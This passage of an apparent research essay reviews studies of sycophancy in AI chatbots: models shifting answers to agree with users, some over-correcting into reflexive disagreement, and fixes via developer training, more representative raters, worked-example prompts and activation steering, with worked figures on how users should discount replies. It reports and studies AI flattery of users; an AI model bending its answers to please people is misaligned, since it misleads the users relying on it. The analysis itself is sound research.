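Some models also tend to disagree with the user. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 on average favoured the opposite of the user's suggestion on debate questions. If such a model contradicts her both times, she again learns nothing about which view is right.

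### Changing the model

There is a good argument that developers should do most of this work. A developer can test a model before release on thousands of prompts that state opposite views, while a user would have to repeat the test for every question she cares about, and again after every update. A less slanted model can also give her information that she couldn't recover by discounting a more slanted model's answers.

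Jiang and colleagues doubt that developers will fix sycophancy, because it keeps users engaged, so they propose software that alerts users to it. But in their own tests, more capable models reversed their judgement to suit the user less often. All eight commercial models did so in at most 17.5% of cases, while only two of the nine open models had rates that low. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's odds of a higher sycophancy score were about a fifth of GPT-4o's.

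The cause of the improvement is less clear. Parikh found that newer models in most families agree less when a user ends with "right?", but still agree more when the user states the same preference another way. None of the four open training pipelines Parikh examined produced this resistance at any stage. Developers of the leading models may have added a training step that the open pipelines lack. That step may have taught models to resist the phrase more than to ignore the user's opinion.

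Choosing different raters could also reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset rated by crowd-workers, but only 1.5 in one that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values. They recommend using more representative raters and checking that the data doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed. They didn't train models on the different datasets to test whether this reduces sycophancy.

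Prompts can help too, but Bhalla and Gligorić found that simply telling models not to be sycophantic made some of them worse. They got much better results by showing each model ten worked examples of how to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to near zero in most models, but pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user.

Over-correction of this kind makes a model's disagreement less informative. Buchan tried to reduce sycophancy by adjusting Llama's internal activity. This cut agreement by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

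Improvement can also be uneven across topics. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user who relied on the average would discount too little on the topics where the slant is most common.

### When the habit outlasts the slant

As models improve, people who have learned to discount their statements may discount them too much. Suppose a developer reduces the fasting chatbot's automatic agreement from 60% to 20%. Its agreement should now raise a user's confidence from 50% to 70%, but someone who still applies the old discount will only reach 57.5%.

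Her average squared error is 0.199, slightly worse than the 0.196 of a reader who takes every reply at face value. With the correct discount it would be 0.190. She is still better off than she was with the old model, when her error was 0.228 even with perfect discounting, because the improved chatbot contradicts her more often when she is wrong and she already gives those replies their full weight. The risk that users will over-correct is therefore a poor reason for developers to leave a slant in place.

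Someone who had learned to distrust every reply would lose more, because she would also fail to benefit from the extra disagreements. Jones and colleagues' students learned to distrust a bad chatbot within four conversations, but none of them used one that later improved, so the experiment didn't measure how quickly trust would return. On contested questions, a user isn't shown a correct answer after the conversation, so she may never find out that her discount is out of date unless the developer publishes new figures with each version.
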